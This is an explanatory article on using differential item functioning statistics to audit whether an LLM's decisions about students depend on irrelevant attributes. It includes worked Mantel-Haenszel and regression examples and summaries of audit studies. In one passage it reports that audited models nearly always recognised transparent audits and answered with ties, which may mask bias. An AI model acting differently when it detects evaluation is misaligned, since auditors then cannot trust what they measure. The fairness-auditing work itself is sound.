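# Differential item functioning as a test of whether an LLM's decisions depend on irrelevant learner attributes

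## What differential item functioning is, and how an LLM decision can take the place of a test item

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people from different groups have the same level of the ability a test question should measure, but different chances of giving a particular response to it. Testing programmes look for DIF to find out whether, for example, a biology question is harder for women than for men who know the same amount of biology. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2025) calls this "a standard analysis for every testing company". The same comparison can be used to check a large language model (LLM) that scores students' essays, places students in courses or recommends a next step, with the model's decision taking the place of the response to a test question. The auditor compares students who are equally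 strong in whatever the decision should depend on, and checks whether the model's decisions differ by gender, race, first language or family income.

### Equal ability, unequal chances

Psychometricians, the statisticians who study tests, call a test question an item. They call the ability behind the answers a latent trait, written θ (theta), because nobody can observe it directly. Let Y = 1 stand for a correct answer and G for the group that a person belongs to. An item shows DIF between groups g and g′ if, at some level of θ,

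P(Y = 1 | θ, G = g) ≠ P(Y = 1 | θ, G = g′).

The bar means "given". Of the two groups, the reference group is the standard of comparison, and the focal group is the one the analyst is checking for a disadvantage.

Without θ in the formula, what remains is impact, the raw difference between the groups. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, gives the example of an item that 62% of males and 48% of females answer correctly. Two quite different situations could produce those figures:

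- Strong students of either sex answer correctly 80% of the time and weak students 40% of the time, but 55% of the males are strong and only 20% of the females. The whole gap is impact.
- In both groups 55% of the students are strong, but strong females answer correctly 66% of the time and weak females 26%, against 80% and 40% for males. The whole gap is DIF.

To tell these situations apart, an analyst has to "compare the comparable" (Dorans and Holland, 1992, *DIF Detection and Description*). Since θ is hidden, the analyst uses an observed substitute, called the matching variable, which is usually the person's total score on the same test.

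*Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) uses two datasets to show that total scores alone can mislead. In the first, 246 men and 405 women took a 20-item test of homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. The men averaged 12.70 and the women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, yet three methods found no item with DIF. The second dataset simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have exactly the same distribution, with a mean of 11.60. Two of its 20 items have DIF built in, and all three methods found both. *Checking Equity* concludes from the homeostasis data that the gender gap reflects a real difference in understanding. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence allows, because neither group reached the 500 people that the most demanding method requires, and matching on the total score cannot reveal a bias that all the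 items share.

### The response curve

The chance of a correct answer, plotted against θ, usually forms a rising S-shaped curve called the item characteristic curve. An item without DIF has the same curve for every group. With uniform DIF, one group's curve lies to the right of the other's, so its members need more ability to have the same chance of answering correctly.

"Uniform" means that the gap between the groups is constant in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In one pair of curves that Briggs plots, a member of the reference group at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a member of the focal group has a 28% chance. At θ = 2 the chances are 92% and 81%. The gap shrinks from 22 percentage points to 11 because both curves flatten near the top, but in log-odds it is 0.96 at every value of θ.

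Nonuniform DIF is a gap that changes size or direction with θ. In a second pair of curves from the same tutorial, the reference group leads by 82% to 65% at θ = 1 and trails by 18% to 35% at θ = −1. The curves cross at θ = 0. If abilities are spread evenly around that point, the average difference between the groups is zero, even though their chances differ at almost every ability level. An analyst who estimates only a single overall gap can miss such an item.

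### Why testing programmes began to examine single items

The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and tests for jobs and college places immediately came under scrutiny. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, consider it reasonable to speculate that fairness became prominent in later theories of test validity at least partly because of the civil rights movement and the war on poverty.

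The first attempts to define fairness dealt with whole tests, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In the 1960s, Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service (ETS) called a test biased if a single prediction line for everyone consistently overestimates or underestimates a group's later results. She applied this definition to SAT scores and college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how a test is used, and that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Cole's 1973 criterion gave people who would succeed the same chance of selection whatever their group. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same rule in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Darlington had already proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict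 unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. The search for a formula for fairness largely stopped after 1976.

All these criteria need a trustworthy record of later success, which is hard to get. Studying single items avoided that need. Under the definition Scheuneman published in 1979, an item is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, regardless of group. Test makers already had a measure of ability in the test score, but a score built from biased items is a poor standard for judging any one of them.

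The Golden Rule lawsuit added pressure by alleging that an ETS licensing exam for insurance agents was racially biased and unrelated to the job, according to *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform*, a retrospective by FairTest, which campaigns against misuse of tests. The 1984 settlement provided for public reporting of results on each item by racial group. Education Week (1984) reported an acknowledgement that this would be unprecedented for ETS, whose existing safeguards were an internal process and outside expert panels. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) described how to test an item by comparing groups' odds of a correct answer among test takers with equal scores.

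### Why a flagged item goes to experts

A DIF statistic measures a difference between groups but does not show why it exists. Often the item also tests a second ability in which the groups differ. In an example from Martinková and colleagues, a question about homeostasis tests English vocabulary as well as physiology because it contains the phrase "hypertension is characteristic of diabetic nephropathy". Whether the second ability belongs in the test depends on the test's purpose and cannot be determined statistically.

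In a Czech entrance exam for medical school, women did better than equally able men on an item about childhood illnesses. The reviewers attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children, but kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. By contrast, Noble and colleagues in 2012 judged five items unfair on a science test for fifth graders in Massachusetts. Of the six items that experts had singled out, these five showed DIF against children from low-income households or children still learning English, including children who had explained the science correctly in interviews.

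Expert judgement alone does no better. When Sudweeks and Tolman examined a 78-item science test in Utah, the experts suspected that one item favoured girls. The statistical analysis did not flag that item but flagged nine others, eight of which were easier for boys.

Briggs therefore calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. A test can also be unfair without any DIF, for instance if one group had less opportunity to learn the material. Likewise, a model whose decisions treat equally prepared students alike does not address why other students are less prepared.

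### From test item to LLM decision

In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning. They suggested one that treats a model's input features as the test items. Researchers have since treated the algorithm's decision as the item instead, and one version of this approach is called differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). The correspondence for an LLM is as follows.

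| In a test | In an audit of an LLM |
|---|---|
| Item | Decision task, such as "recommend this student for the advanced reading group or not" |
| Response (correct or incorrect) | Decision (recommended or not) |
| Examinee | Learner whose work or record the model receives |
| Ability, θ | Justified basis of the decision, here reading ability |
| Matching variable, usually the total score | An observed measure of that basis, such as an earlier reading test |
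| Reference and focal groups | Learners who differ in an attribute that should not matter, such as first language |

The formula stays the same, with Y = 1 now meaning that the model recommends the student. The auditor has to settle two matters that a test maker can usually take for granted. The first is which decision counts as the disadvantage. A correct answer is plainly better than a wrong one, but a place in a remedial class may help one child and hold another back. The second is the justified basis, meaning what a recommendation should depend on. A test comes with a specification of what it should measure, but a school may never have written one for its recommendations.

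Beyond this, an LLM audit differs from a DIF study of a test in three ways that affect its conclusions.

When an LLM decision takes the place of a test item, the LLM produces the response instead of the learner. The explanation of DIF then lies in the model and its input, rather than in how examinees deal with the item. For example, a model might recommend one of two equally good readers and pass over the other because of a first name in the file, or a turn of phrase more common among second-language writers. Even a thousand decisions about a thousand learners sample only one model under one set of instructions, so a new version or a reworded prompt may change the pattern.

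On a test with 20 or 40 questions, the total score can serve as the matching variable. A model that makes one recommendation per student produces no such total, so the auditor must match students on an outside measure, such as a prior test or a teacher's rating. Matching on the model's own estimate of ability is risky because that estimate may contain the bias under investigation.

The auditor can rerun the model on the same file with only the attribute changed, for example by using a different name, whereas nobody can retake a test as a member of another group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this for hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned contrasts between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.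 The method could detect differences, since its estimates tracked the size of disparities that the researchers had planted.

The null result still doesn't clearly show that the models are unbiased. They nearly always recognised transparent audits, and they declared a tie in every comparison of otherwise identical applications, whether the varying detail was race or a hobby. The effect of the candidates' order on the page was as large as any demographic effect in the study. Swapping names also tests only the effect of the name, whereas a real student's dialect, school and choice of essay topic may all indicate the same group. A comparison of real learners matched on ability can detect dependence on any of these, but it lacks the control of an experiment. If the matching variable is poor, the difference it finds may be impact rather than differential item functioning.

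### Studies in which the LLM is the examinee

In some recent work that combines DIF and LLMs for a different purpose, the LLM takes the test. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. It looks for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for a machine, so that teachers can design assessments with AI use in mind. The human answers came from 931 students on a 22-item chemistry test and more than 4,800 candidates on the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. The chatbot answers came from six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot took both tests 20 times, which gave 120 artificial students.

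For each item, the researchers matched humans and chatbots on their score from all the other items and fitted a logistic regression, a model of the log-odds of a correct answer. This flagged ten items on the entrance exam and ten chemistry items, of which four favoured the chatbots and six the students. On a chemistry item about the conservation of matter, 98% of the chatbot runs and 48% of the students were correct. On one that required reading diagrams of solutions, 67% of the chatbot runs and 97% of the students were correct. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of humans and repeated the analysis 50 times. This flagged no entrance exam items, but it repeatedly flagged a few chemistry items, including one of the ten flagged earlier. Those items correlated only weakly with the rest of the test, and the researchers recommend excluding such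 items beforehand.

In this design θ is the chatbot's own ability and the group variable separates machines from people, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would treat two equally prepared students differently. The same limitation applies to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares how language models answer the same benchmark questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items showed DIF relative to English, and the rate reached 63% for Swahili and Telugu. Those figures are a reason to doubt that an item is equally difficult for a model in every language, but they don't show how a model would grade a pupil whose first language is Swahili.

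## A course placement tested by hand with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure needs only counts and a calculator, so a reader can work through a complete DIF analysis of an LLM's decisions by hand. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for retrospective studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer later applied it to test items.

The following example is hypothetical. A school has an LLM read the files of 1,000 learners and decide whether to recommend each one for an advanced mathematics course. The reference group is the 500 learners who grew up speaking the language of instruction, and the focal group is the 500 who learned it later. All of them have taken an exam that teachers marked without seeing the LLM's output. The auditor uses the exam scores as the matching variable and sorts the learners into three score bands.

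| Exam band | Reference: recommended / not | Focal: recommended / not | Share recommended | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 80 | 24 / 176 | 20% against 12% | 1.83 |
| Middle | 100 / 100 | 70 / 130 | 50% against 35% | 1.86 |
| High | 160 / 40 | 68 / 32 | 80% against 68% | 1.88 |
| All | 280 / 220 | 162 / 338 | 56% against 32.4% | 2.66 |

The raw gap is 23.6 percentage points. Some of it is impact, because 200 reference learners but only 100 focal learners are in the high band, and the model recommends strong learners more often in both groups. But a gap of 8 to 15 points remains within every band.

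### From three bands to one ratio

In the low band the odds of a recommendation are 20/80 = 0.25 for the reference group and 24/176 = 0.136 for the focal group, which gives an odds ratio of 1.83. Write a and b for the reference learners recommended and not recommended, c and d for the focal learners, and N for everyone in the band. The band's odds ratio is then ad/bc, and the Mantel-Haenszel ratio pools the bands:

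α = Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N).

| Exam band | N | ad/N | bc/N | Expected a | Variance of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 11.73 | 6.40 | 14.67 | 8.37 |
| Middle | 400 | 32.50 | 17.50 | 85.00 | 24.50 |
| High | 300 | 17.07 | 9.07 | 152.00 | 12.20 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 61.30 | 32.97 | 251.67 | 45.07 |

The pooled ratio is 61.30/32.97 = 1.86. Among learners in the same exam band, the odds of a recommendation are 1.86 times as high for the reference group. The probabilities differ by a smaller factor, at 80% and 68% in the high band. The pooled ratio is an average of the three band ratios weighted by bc/N, and the middle band contributes just over half of it. Since the three ratios are nearly equal, the DIF is almost perfectly uniform and a single number describes it well.

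The last two columns of the table serve to test whether chance could explain the difference. The model recommended 44 of the 300 learners in the low band. If group made no difference there, the 100 reference learners would on average have received a third of those recommendations, or 14.67. Over all bands the expected number is 251.67, and the actual number is 280. The variance in each band is the product of the two group sizes and the two outcome totals, divided by N²(N − 1). The test statistic is

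χ² = (|280 − 251.67| − 0.5)² / 45.07 = 17.2.

The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for using the smooth chi-square distribution to approximate counts that change in whole steps. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 17.2 or more would occur about three times in 100,000 if the model's recommendations did not depend on group within the bands.

For a school, a gap in percentage points is easier to judge than an odds ratio. The auditor can average the band gaps using the focal group's own distribution, in which 40% of learners are in the low band, 40% in the middle and 20% at the top:

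0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 12 = 11.6 points.

This is the gap standardised to the focal group. If the model had recommended focal learners at the reference group's rate in each band, it would have recommended 220 of them instead of 162. The 58 missing recommendations account for 11.6 points of the raw gap, and the other 12 points come from the difference in exam marks.

### The ETS size categories

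ETS reports the Mantel-Haenszel result on its own scale of item difficulty, as

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α).

The factor 2.35 is approximately 4/1.7 and converts log-odds into units of that scale. Negative values mean that the item is harder for the focal group. For the placement, −2.35 × ln(1.86) = −1.46. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules by which ETS sorts test questions:

- Category A: MH D-DIF is not significantly different from zero, or its absolute value is below 1.0.
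- Category C: the absolute value is at least 1.5 and also significantly greater than 1.0.
- Category B: everything else.

The boundaries of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. At 1.46, the placement is in category B, just short of C. It also fails the second condition for C, which is that the MH D-DIF be significantly beyond 1.0. Its standard error is about 0.35, so the estimate is only 1.3 standard errors beyond 1.0, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. With 10,000 learners and the same percentages, the placement would easily meet this second condition, but it would stay in B because 1.46 is still less than 1.5.

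The placement's MH D-DIF is almost the same as that of item 20 in a 31-item mathematics test that Briggs analyses. That item has an MH D-DIF of −1.45, and 27.8% of males and 16.4% of females answered it correctly. Eight of the 31 items differ significantly between the sexes, but five of them belong in category A because the differences are small.

ETS test developers choose category A questions first and use B questions only when they cannot otherwise meet the test's specifications. They may use a C question only if it is essential, with a documented reason and a second reviewer's agreement. The placement decision would be usable under these rules, but that is a poor reason for a school to accept it. A B question has little effect on anyone's total score because it is one of dozens on a test, whereas the learner's whole outcome here is whether they receive the recommendation.

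The C category is also hard to reach. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true value is exactly −1.5 will produce an estimate closer to zero in about half of all samples, however many people take the test.

### Bands, matching scores and crossing gaps

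The procedure treats everyone in a band as equally able. With only three bands, the choice of boundaries can change the DIF category. If the auditor merges the low and middle bands, the same 1,000 recommendations give a pooled ratio of 2.09 and an MH D-DIF of −1.73, which meets both conditions for category C. The reference group has a higher proportion of strong learners in the merged band, so the pooled ratio includes some of the effect of ability as well as any effect of group membership.

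The original bands may have the same defect. Suppose the model recommends 65% of learners in the upper half of the middle band and 20% in the lower half, regardless of group. If two thirds of the reference learners but one third of the focal learners are in the upper half, the overall rates are 50% and 35%, as in the table. The auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with narrower bands and see whether the ratio falls. However, very narrow bands contain too few learners to compare. Briggs uses ten bands, with 99 to 194 people in each.

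Narrow bands still don't help if the exam measures the wrong mix of skills. In Zieky's example, a fair geometry question can show DIF on a test that is mostly algebra. If the advanced course depends heavily on geometry and the exam does not, a model that correctly uses evidence of geometry skills in the files may appear to favour a group.

In an ordinary test, the matching score includes the answer to the item under study. Holland and Thayer kept the studied item in the total because, under the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, people with equal totals have the same chance of answering each item correctly whatever their ability, as long as no item has DIF. Without the studied item, this is no longer true. People from the stronger group tend to be slightly more able than others with the same score, so a fair item can seem to favour them. An outside exam score does not include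 the LLM's recommendation. Because the reference group here is stronger overall, the ratio can therefore rise above 1 even for a fair model, by an amount that depends on the exam's measurement error.

The exam may also contain biased questions. To address this, ETS runs a preliminary DIF analysis, removes questions with elevated DIF values from the matching score, and repeats the analysis. Zwick found that this refinement improves detection when the DIF runs mostly in one direction but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced between directions, and recommends it when the pattern is unknown. An auditor can refine the placement exam score in the same way before using it to judge the model.

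Finally, the pooled ratio has little power when the gap changes direction between bands. A second constructed case has 100 learners from each group in each band. The model recommends 30% of the reference group and 45% of the focal group in the low band, 50% of both in the middle band, and 70% and 55% in the high band. The odds ratios are 0.52, 1 and 1.91, but the pooled ratio is exactly 1 and the standardised gap is zero. Only the separate bands show that high-band focal learners are losing places. Logistic regression can test for this pattern formally.

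### Thousands of runs and a limited number of learners

A testing programme has to find people to sit its tests, whereas an auditor can obtain another thousand model decisions for very little money, so statistical significance is a much weaker reason for concern in an audit. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 49% of the other, the difference becomes significant at around 19,000 independent decisions per group. Yet the odds ratio is only 1.04 and the MH D-DIF about −0.09, well within category A. The size condition in the ETS rules is useful here because its threshold stays the same as the sample grows.

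Cheap decisions also tempt auditors to run the model several times on each learner and count every run as a new observation. But a second run on the same file mostly repeats the first. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for programming problems, with 16 models, 99 problems, two prompts and five runs each. About 80% of the problems produced five passes or five failures. The median correlation between runs on the same problem, ρ, was 0.744. Treating R correlated runs per problem as independent understates the variance by a factor called the design effect:

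1 + (R − 1)ρ.

With five runs this is about 4, so confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be.

Suppose the school's model ran five times on each learner and the percentages stayed the same. An analysis that treated the 5,000 decisions as independent would give a chi-square of about 89 instead of 17. But if runs on the same learner had a correlation of 0.744, the 5,000 decisions would carry only as much information as about 1,260 independent ones. Even with unlimited runs, 1,000 learners could not provide more information than about 1,340 independent decisions. The correlation for placements may well differ from that for code, and it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' results, two or three runs per learner are enough to estimate it.

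There are several ways to count correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper on the statistics of model evaluations, gives a clustered standard error, which in this setting treats all runs on one learner as a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of runs, s a run's result and s̄ the average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs on the same learner. If those runs always agree, each learner counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method in its audit of about 2 billion data points, averaging the results for each audited entity before running any test. For placements, this would mean averaging the results for each learner.

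The right interval also depends on which learners the question is about. The naive interval is too narrow for predicting how the model will treat next year's learners. It is too wide for estimating how the model treats these 1,000, because it counts stable differences between learners as noise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the naive interval was off by a factor of about two in each case.

Spending money on more learners usually helps more than spending it on more runs. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Repetition makes more sense when each additional case is expensive. Five runs were optimal if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one model response. An independently marked exam may well cost that much more than a model call, so a few runs per learner can be reasonable.

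### Many decisions tested at once

A school might use the same model for forty different decisions, such as courses, reading groups and support sessions. Even if none has DIF, testing each at the 5% level will flag two on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, concludes from a simulation that when a programme flags only about 5% of items, many of those flags may be false. Raising the threshold removes some false flags but also misses real cases of DIF.

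An audit of HarmBench, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmful requests, shows how much the error rate matters. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 prompts. The models are the examinees here, as in the chatbot studies of chemistry questions, but the same statistics apply to decisions about learners. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse and computed a Mantel-Haenszel ratio for each prompt.

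With so few models, the usual chi-square threshold is unreliable, so the researchers simulated their own:

1. They fitted an item response model in which the developer has no effect.
2. They used it to generate 5,000 artificial sets of results, keeping the real group labels.
3. They computed the absolute log odds ratio for every prompt in every artificial set.
4. They recorded the largest value in each set and took the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff.

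Without DIF, only 5% of the artificial sets contain any value above this cutoff, so it controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false flag among all the tests. Using a separate cutoff for each prompt, which ignores the number of tests, flagged 94 prompts, while the family-wise cutoff flagged 13. In a comparison of closed and open-weight models, the separate cutoffs flagged 41 prompts and the family-wise cutoff flagged none.

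Finding no flags in the second comparison does not prove that it is free of DIF. The separate cutoffs produced 41 flags, twice the 20 or so expected by chance, and a family-wise cutoff reduces false alarms but can miss small effects. The 13 flags are uncertain too, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent examinees, which may inflate the differences. The flags also depended on the matching variable. Only one remained when Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately within direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests. The single score may have mixed different abilities, but the narrower scores could also have absorbed real differences between the developers.

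An auditor of forty school decisions could build a similar cutoff by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among learners in the same exam band, recalculating all forty ratios and keeping the largest each time. This preserves the links between decisions about the same learner. The placement result would remain significant even under the cruder Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests to give a threshold of 0.00125. The placement's p-value is about 0.00003.

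For large exploratory audits, many researchers instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/m. The auditor finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold and flags every test up to that rank. Young and Matthews (2026) corrected for the false discovery rate in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant. A correction only works if it covers every test the auditor tried, so it is a good idea to choose the main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

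### Testing against a tolerable gap

Corrections for multiple testing still leave zero as the standard of comparison. With enough learners, any real gap becomes significant under any correction, however small it is. An auditor can avoid this by asking whether the gap exceeds a size that somebody has declared tolerable in advance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, set out the statistics for this approach in October 2026. With ε for the gap and ε₀ for the tolerance, the hypotheses are

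H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀.

The test sets its threshold as if the true gap were exactly ε₀, because this is the tolerable gap most easily mistaken for a violation. It also gives a lower confidence bound for the gap, and the auditor declares a violation only if this bound is above ε₀.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants rated as high risk, a larger share of African-American than of white defendants reoffended, and the 90% lower bound for the difference was 2.51 percentage points. This bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3 points, so the verdict depends on the choice of tolerance, which cannot be determined statistically.

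In the constructed placement, the standardised gap of 11.6 points has a standard error of about 2.9. Using a normal approximation for illustration, its one-sided 95% lower bound is 6.8 points. The auditor could therefore certify a violation if the school had set a tolerance of 5 points, but not if it had set 10, even though the estimate itself is above 10.

Tang and colleagues separate this kind of certification from screening, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm. In one simulation, half of the 26 groups were 25 points above the tolerance, on a scale where individual results had a standard deviation of 100. The certification test found 19% of these violations, while the most sensitive screening test found 58%. On average, 4% of the certification test's flags were false, compared with 16% of the screening test's. A school could reasonably screen all its decisions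 with a sensitive test, then collect new data on the flagged ones before making an accusation.

To show that a gap is tolerable, the auditor needs an upper bound on it that is below the tolerance. Failing to certify a violation is not enough, since a small or noisy sample will rarely certify one. Young and Matthews used equivalence tests for this. Every difference in the models' pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid decisions, however, the first of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report that they detected no difference, without claiming to have proved that none exists.

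## A grade-retention algorithm tested with kindergarten scores as the matching variable

The placement example used invented recommendations, but the same tests work on the output of a real algorithm. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied them to an algorithm that decides which children should repeat kindergarten. The tests detect what Suk and Han call differential algorithmic functioning (DAF).

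Let D = 1 mean that the algorithm retains a child, which here is the disadvantage. W stands for what Suk and Han call the fair attribute, the justified basis of the decision. An algorithm shows DAF if, at some value of W,

P(D = 1 | W, G = g) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = g′).

This is the DIF formula with the decision in place of the answer and W in place of θ. Unlike θ, W can be something observed, such as a test score, and can consist of several variables. Like DIF, DAF can be uniform or nonuniform.

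### DAF and the parity criteria

Machine-learning researchers have their own criteria for group fairness. In the table, Y stands for the actual outcome, which here is whether the school retained the child.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | For boys and girls |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(D = 1) | The algorithm retains the same share of each |
| Conditional statistical parity | P(D = 1) given legitimate factors | It retains the same share of boys and girls with equal achievement |
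| Separation | P(D = 1) given Y | It retains the same share of those the schools retained, and of those they promoted |
| Sufficiency | P(Y = 1) given D | Of those it would retain, the schools retained the same share |

If the variables in W are the legitimate factors, DAF is a violation of conditional statistical parity. Suk and Han acknowledge this overlap, and they add a distinction between uniform and nonuniform gaps, with tests for each. There is also a legal argument for comparing people in this way. Iritie and Lenders (2024) report in *From Laws to Algorithms* that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell advocated conditional demographic parity in 2021 as a standard that fits non-discrimination law.

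An algorithm can violate statistical parity without any DAF if the whole gap is impact, and it can satisfy statistical parity despite DAF if gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

Separation treats the schools' decisions as the truth, whereas DAF compares children with similar kindergarten scores. Suppose schools retained 20% of low-scoring boys and 10% of low-scoring girls, and an algorithm reproduces all of those decisions. The algorithm satisfies separation perfectly, because in both groups it retains exactly the children the schools retained. Yet it has DAF, with an odds ratio of 2.25 among low-scoring children. An algorithm trained on past decisions can therefore satisfy separation while reproducing the schools' bias.

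### What the two group terms in a logistic regression detect

Besides the Mantel-Haenszel test, Suk and Han use a logistic regression that keeps W as a continuous score:

logit P(D = 1) = α0 + α1W + α2G + α3WG.

The logit is the log-odds, and G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. At any value of W, the gap between the groups is α2 + α3W. If α3 is zero, the gap is always α2 and any DAF is uniform. If α3 is not zero, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as W changes, so the DAF is nonuniform whatever the value of α2. A likelihood-ratio test detects either kind of DAF by comparing the model's fit with and without the two group terms.

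This test detects the pattern that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure missed in the second constructed placement case, where the gap changes direction between exam bands. When the bands are coded as −1, 0 and 1, the regression fits the recommendation rates exactly, with α1 = 0.85, α2 = 0 and α3 = −0.65. The chi-square for α3 is 9.65 (p ≈ 0.002).

The value of α2 depends on how the bands are numbered. If the auditor numbers the same bands 1, 2 and 3, α3 stays at −0.65 but α2 becomes 1.29, which is the gap in a band 0 that doesn't exist. When α3 is not zero, reporting the gap at several real values of W is better than interpreting α2 alone. The regression also assumes that the log-odds change linearly with W, and the test can produce false positives if they don't.

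### The residual-based test

The third test drops the straight-line assumption. It works as follows:

1. Predict each decision from W alone, ignoring the group. Suk and Han use SuperLearner, which combines the predictions of several models, here a generalised linear model, a random forest and a neural network.
2. Subtract the prediction from the decision to get a residual. A child with a predicted probability of 0.3 has a residual of 0.7 if the algorithm retains them and −0.3 if it promotes them.
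3. Compare the groups' average residuals. A difference indicates uniform DAF.
4. Compare the groups' average squared residuals. A difference indicates nonuniform DAF.
5. Combine the two differences, each measured from its expected value, into one chi-square statistic that responds to either kind.

In the constructed case with crossing gaps, the prediction from the exam band alone is 37.5%, 50% or 62.5%, depending on the band. The average residual is zero in both groups because the errors in the low and high bands cancel. The average squared residual is lower for the reference group (0.227) than for the focal group (0.252) because the model's recommendations follow the exam more closely for reference learners.

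Suk and Han compared the tests on simulated decisions about 1,000 people in each group, repeating each design 1,000 times. They built in a DAF of 0.4 log-odds, an odds ratio of 1.49. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test was significant when W was continuous.

| Test | No DAF | Uniform DAF | Nonuniform DAF that cancels out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 4.0 | 94.5 | 4.1 |
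| Mantel-Haenszel | 4.1 | 97.2 | 4.8 |
| Logistic regression, α2 | 4.4 | 97.4 | 3.3 |
| Logistic regression, α3 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 88.1 |
| Average residual | 4.0 | 97.4 | 3.8 |
| Average squared residual | 6.0 | 10.3 | 85.7 |

The squared residuals usually detected DAF that cancels out, but they also flagged uniform DAF as nonuniform in about 10% of runs, twice the intended rate.

### The retention study

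The data came from a survey that followed a nationally representative sample of US children who were in kindergarten in autumn 1998. For 11,532 of them, Suk and Han knew whether the school had retained them by spring 2000. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict retention from 60 covariates. These included test scores, the mother's education, the number of books at home and teachers' ratings of self-control. They also included gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity and poverty, the four attributes the audit later tested.

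The researchers built the matching variable, W, from six kindergarten scores in reading, mathematics and general knowledge, with each subject tested in autumn and spring. Because the scores overlap heavily, they used factor analysis to reduce them to a single measure of general achievement. They divided this measure into 20 bands for the Mantel-Haenszel test and left it undivided for the other two tests.

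The random forest estimates each child's probability of retention, and the algorithm retains the child if that probability reaches a threshold. Since schools retain few children, Suk and Han tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. Statistical parity failed for all four attributes at every threshold. For gender, race and ethnicity, all three methods found DAF at thresholds up to 0.40 but not above. Logistic regression and the residual-based test showed that the DAF was nonuniform.

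For poverty, the residual-based test detected nonuniform DAF at thresholds below 0.40, but logistic regression detected none at any threshold. Suk and Han suggest that the two tests may differ in their power to detect it. The residual-based result could also be partly spurious, because that test produced extra false alarms in the simulation.

### Whether a higher threshold removes the DAF

Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF. But the algorithm retains fewer children at a higher threshold, and with few retentions a test may miss a remaining gap. They do not address this possibility.

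A rough calculation, which is not part of the study, shows how much the retention rate could affect the test's ability to detect a gap. Suppose that each group contains half of the 11,532 children, that the odds of retention are 1.49 times as high in one group as in the other, and that, for simplicity, the test omits the matching. At the 5% level, the test would detect the gap about 95% of the time if the algorithm retained 3% of the children (346), but only about 32% of the time if it retained 0.5% (58).

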